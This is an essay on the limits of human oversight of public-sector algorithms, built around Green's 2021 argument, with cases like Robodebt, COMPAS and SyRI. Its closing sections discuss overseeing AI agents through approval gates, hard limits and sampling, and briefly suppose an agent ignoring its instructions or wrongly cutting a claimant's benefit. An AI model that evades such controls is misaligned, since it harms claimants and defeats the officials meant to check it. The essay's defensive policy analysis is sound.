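Officials who checked Robodebt notices one at a time could not have made income averaging lawful. Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) that governments invite this kind of failure whenever they accept a doubtful system on condition that a person checks its results. He wants agencies to prove that both the system and the human checks work before they use either, and he wants the public, or a body accountable to it, to approve the plan.

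### The case against relying on reviewers

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen require that a person keep some discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. The sample isn't representative, since ten of the documents concern already controversial American risk scores for courts and child welfare.

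Green's first objection applies to all three groups. Lawmakers assume that people can check automated decisions, but most of the evidence suggests that they do it badly. In London, for example, police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they really were. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.

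Green overstates his case a little when he concludes that people are unable to oversee algorithms. He himself mentions child-protection workers who resisted wrong scores, and later research found that a tenth of judges in one bail court did better than the algorithm. But his proposal depends only on the weaker claim that an agency cannot assume its reviewers will succeed.

Green's second objection is that the promise of a human check makes faulty systems easier to approve. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. It doubted the score's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges' freedom to disagree with it. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point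 in showing judges a score that may not change any.

The court's position is slightly more defensible than that, because a score could properly influence borderline sentences and still have made no difference to Loomis's sentence. But Green is right that the court trusted judges to recognise bad scores without good evidence that they could.

Vendors and managers also shift blame down to the reviewer. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers, with the chief saying that "what failed was a horrible investigation". He had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but they had not chosen the system. In a 2024 settlement, the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone, a rule their leaders could have adopted before the arrest.

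Green adds that even perfect reviewers would not answer every objection. If a city uses cameras to track people who have done nothing wrong, accurate matches may make the injustice worse, and a good review process makes the cameras harder to argue against. This is convincing for systems with an objectionable purpose, but much less so for rent support, where the aim is reasonable and a reviewer who catches duplicated wages improves the decision.

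### Proof first, then a public decision

In the first stage of Green's alternative, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate they become. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm proves in open, rigorous tests.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
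|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly people, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Adding up a month's wages needs hardly any discretion, so the housing agency could leave it to well-tested software. An official might still decide whether to excuse a claimant who reported a pay rise late because she was in hospital, since that takes much more discretion.

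When people and software share a decision, Green wants the agency to test them together. He suggests starting with a quick, cheap online experiment with members of the public, then repeating it with the staff who would do the work. If the housing officials did no better with the score than without it, the city should not introduce it. An agency that passes the test has to keep monitoring, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

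In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and asks for approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Under it, a city department that wants surveillance technology must publish a report on its uses and effects, and can go ahead only if the council approves after discussing the report at an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how it dealt with them. This is a weaker check than a council vote because the agency that wants the system also makes the final decision, although a court may later examine whether it took the comments seriously.

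A small city could hardly afford to run its own experiments, and it can't simply rely on another city's results because, as Green acknowledges, people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details. The burden of proof is also uneven, since the agency has to justify new software but not its reliance on officials who may already be slow, inconsistent or prejudiced. Green replies that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping things as they are. In practice it often will, so comparing the algorithm with current decisions is probably the most important part of the test.

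Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems start, public bodies will have to assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it, and describe how people will oversee it. They will not have to show that the oversight works or ask anyone to vote on it.

### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues modelled the word "humanwashing" on greenwashing, in which a company advertises its recycled packaging but doesn't mention its emissions. An agency is humanwashing if it advertises a "human in the loop" without disclosing that this person has forty files to review.

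They think the loop metaphor is partly to blame. In a remotely operated machine, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back, and a person can sit in that circuit. A benefits decision has no such circuit. The information about the cleaner came from her employers and the refusal went to her, so the official learns of the mistake only if she complains. People also say a colleague keeps them "in the loop" when they receive information they don't normally have to act on. Wilson and colleagues accept the metaphor for systems that learn from people's corrections, but point out that engineers designed those corrections to train the system, not to protect anyone from it.

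Better wording would have a limited effect. Baum and Laux defined the loop terms precisely, and an agency could mislead people just as easily by promising "expert review". Wilson and colleagues more usefully suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether there is any evidence of it. An agency that cannot answer may still have good reviewers, but it should not advertise them as a safeguard.

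### What a hearing is worth

Green judges human oversight mainly by its results, but a hearing can matter to the cleaner even if it doesn't make the agency more accurate. Suppose two cities both get 5% of their refusals wrong. In one, an official has to listen to her and answer what she says, while in the other she gets only a letter. Most people would prefer to live in the first city, and the chance of winning would be only part of the reason.

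The British researcher Reuben Binns develops this idea as individual justice, which means that an authority should judge each person on the facts of their own case. Green agrees with Binns that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision involves ethical questions or depends on context. Green also notes that people find it dehumanising when an algorithm evaluates them.

This is a good defence of hearings, but it does not defend the official who pressed "confirm", since he neither improved the decision nor listened to anybody. Hearings could also do harm if officials who listen make more mistakes, because another claimant may lose her home as a result. Letting officials correct facts freely while controlling their other overrides would reduce that harm.

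Institutional review has its own limitation, since it cannot take account of each individual's circumstances. A council that approves the software in January does not know that two cleaning firms will merge in March. Somebody at the meeting might ask what happens when employers merge, which could protect hundreds of people, but if nobody does, the cleaner still needs an official who can look at her payslips.

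A vote, like a signature, can also legitimise a bad system. Australian ministers approved Robodebt, and a majority on a council may accept software that treats a minority harshly. The Brazilian cleaner may have no vote at all. Green does not propose removing human oversight, and the two kinds of review are better at different things. A council can reject a threshold of 70, which the official cannot do, while the official can delete the second March.

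### Registers, juries and people who know the work

Wilson and colleagues remark that people rarely describe those subject to a decision as being in the loop. Governments have tried several ways to involve them and other citizens in oversight.

The simplest oversight tool is a public register that lists the algorithms an authority uses. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in September 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022. The British government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records of their algorithms. By November none had done so under the new requirement, though the first batch appeared in December. There seems to be no well-documented case in which a register entry by itself stopped a system. An entry is probably most useful to a journalist or lawyer who already suspects a problem and needs to know which program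 to ask about.

In a citizens' jury, a small group of residents hears evidence for several days and then makes recommendations. The ICO helped to set up two in 2019, in Coventry and Manchester, to consider whether people should get explanations of AI decisions even if that made the AI less accurate. For medical decisions the jurors generally put accuracy first, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much. The regulator used the results in its guidance the next year, although influencing official advice is less direct than changing a particular system. Unless the organisers pay jurors properly, juries also exclude people who cannot easily take a week off work, such as a cleaner with two employers.

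Amsterdam went further and consulted affected people during design. It was developing software called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, and presented the plan to its Participation Council, which includes people who receive benefits. The council opposed it. The city still ran a pilot in 2023, found that the model was biased and no better than its caseworkers, and abandoned it. This is one of the closest real examples of Green's first stage, because the city tested the software in use before adopting it fully. It is weaker evidence for participation, because the city abandoned the software over the pilot's results rather than the council's objections, even though the council's doubts proved justified.

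Workers' representatives have more formal power in some countries. German works councils have a co-determination right over technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so an employer generally needs their agreement before recording how quickly staff confirm scores. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires platforms to involve workers' representatives in evaluating automated systems at least every two years. It is too early to say what this requirement will achieve.

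An Italian case suggests that unions can challenge automated decisions in court. Deliveroo ranked its riders partly by reliability, and higher-ranked riders could choose their shifts first. In December 2020 a court in Bologna held that the ranking was discriminatory because it treated riders who missed a shift due to a strike or illness the same as those who just did not turn up. Deliveroo had already dropped the system, but the ruling may have discouraged other companies from copying it.

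### Collective complaints

The clearest evidence that citizens can stop an automated system comes from complaints they bring jointly. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, which combined data from several Dutch authorities to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers had sued the state. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked, and the government did not appeal.

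Six months later, the British Home Office scrapped software that rated visa applicants red, amber or green, partly by nationality. A court was due to hear a migrants' rights group's challenge to the software shortly afterward. Officials had made the final decisions on those visas, so the system had human oversight of a kind. That same August, students protested against the algorithm that had lowered their exam grades, and the government returned to teachers' grades within days. The complaint that led to Uber's fine in 2026 was also collective.

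Green credits political campaigns by local activists with persuading several American jurisdictions to ban police facial recognition or predictive policing, despite resistance from the agencies. But New Orleans partly lifted its ban in 2022. In Europe, 62 organisations called for bans on certain uses of AI before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal prohibited some uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, but allowed most of the uses the organisations wanted banned.

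These cases make success look more likely than it is, because failed campaigns attract less attention. In nearly all of them, citizens either went to somebody with the power to stop the system, such as a judge or a council, or embarrassed a government into stopping it. Amsterdam's claimants, by contrast, could only advise. Most of the successes also came after the software had been in use for some time, so a vote before its introduction would have done more for the people it harmed.

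### Agents that take many steps

Individual review becomes harder when an authority uses an AI agent, which pursues a goal by planning and carrying out a series of actions. Regulators in the Global Privacy Assembly responded with a resolution on agentic AI, adopted in Brussels in November 2026. According to LSDI's *IA agentica, la GPA richiama la supervisione umana*, the resolution affirms that data protection duties apply to agents and stresses human oversight. It also urges organisations to consider privacy risks when they design or use agents, according to a Hong Kong news report, HK01's *私隱公署打擊「起底」奪全球執法大獎 牽頭草擬代理式AI私隱決議* (2026).

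Human oversight is harder to carry out than to call for. Suppose the housing agency's agent handles 500 claims a day and takes 40 steps on each, such as fetching wage reports, calculating income, and writing and sending a letter. If officials had to approve every step, they would have 20,000 approvals a day. At ten seconds each, that is about 56 hours of work, enough to occupy seven people full-time. They would probably still miss the duplicated month, because each step looks right by itself.

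The agent could instead need officials' approval only for actions that would do serious harm if they were wrong. If 100 of the 500 claims end in a proposed refusal, two officials could spend nearly ten minutes on each. They would need to see the original payslips, because a summary by the agent would repeat the agent's mistake.

Limits set in advance can cover the other steps. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish controlling what data an agent can reach from controlling what it can do. The housing agent may need to read payroll records, but that is no reason to let it stop a payment. A separate program could block any refusal that lacks an official's approval, so the limit would hold even if the agent ignored its instructions. In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie similarly wants developers to build existing privacy rights into agents as enforceable controls, including a gate that checks data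 before it leaves the system.

Such limits work as fast as the agent does and apply to every case, but they stop only the actions that somebody foresaw. A limit that forbids the agent from refusing rent support would not stop it from wrongly halving the cleaner's.

Reviewing samples can reveal errors that the limits missed. Auditors should sample whole cases rather than single steps, because a mistake in the third step can affect the 37 that follow. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, about 4% of claims, or 20 a day, contain at least one wrong step. A daily sample of 50 claims would include about two of these, enough to reveal a recurring fault within a week or so, but the other 18 people a day would already have received their letters. Sampling alone is therefore acceptable when the error is an unnecessary request for a payslip, but not when it is a wrongful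 refusal nine days before the rent is due.

An agency will probably need all three methods, with approval reserved for the few actions that are hard to undo. If it uses limits and samples to oversee its refusals, the rules for automated decisions apply.

Lawyers disagree about how well those rules fit agents. Min, in *The ADM moment*, expects privacy law to matter more than special AI statutes, and cites the Australian and Californian rules that start within weeks of each other. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, thinks the law fits agents poorly because it assumes that people consent to known purposes, while an agent can devise its own way of pursuing an open-ended goal. Both may be right, since the rules can still cover an agent's refusal of a claim however many steps led to it, but it is hard to tell the claimant in advance what the agent will do with her data.

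### Agents that act for people

People are also starting to use agents of their own. The ICO's call for evidence on agentic AI closed in mid-November 2026, and guidance should follow in spring 2027. In the meantime, in the blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), one of the regulator's directors, advises people to check when an agent needs their approval, start with the most limited mode, and see whether a permission is for one task or continues afterwards. People also don't have to connect every account the agent suggests. Malcolm treats booking a restaurant as low-risk, but warns that mistakes can grow when an agent acts alone. Agents may also use other people's information, such as the details of a user's contacts.

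This advice puts much of the work on users, as the conduct account of digital citizenship does. But Malcolm says the regulator will act against companies that rush to market without meaningful controls. Approval is also more practical for a personal agent than in a benefits office, because one person's agent takes far fewer important actions.

An AI agent could help the cleaner by comparing her payslips with the agency's records, finding the second March and drafting an objection the same evening. This would reduce the advantage of people who are good at complaining. She should read the letter before it is sent, since she is responsible for what it declares about her wages. If many claimants used AI agents this way, the agency would get far more objections and might be tempted to have its own AI agent answer them. The exchange between the two programs could then last until her rent was overdue,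 unless the agency sent every objection to a refusal straight to an official.
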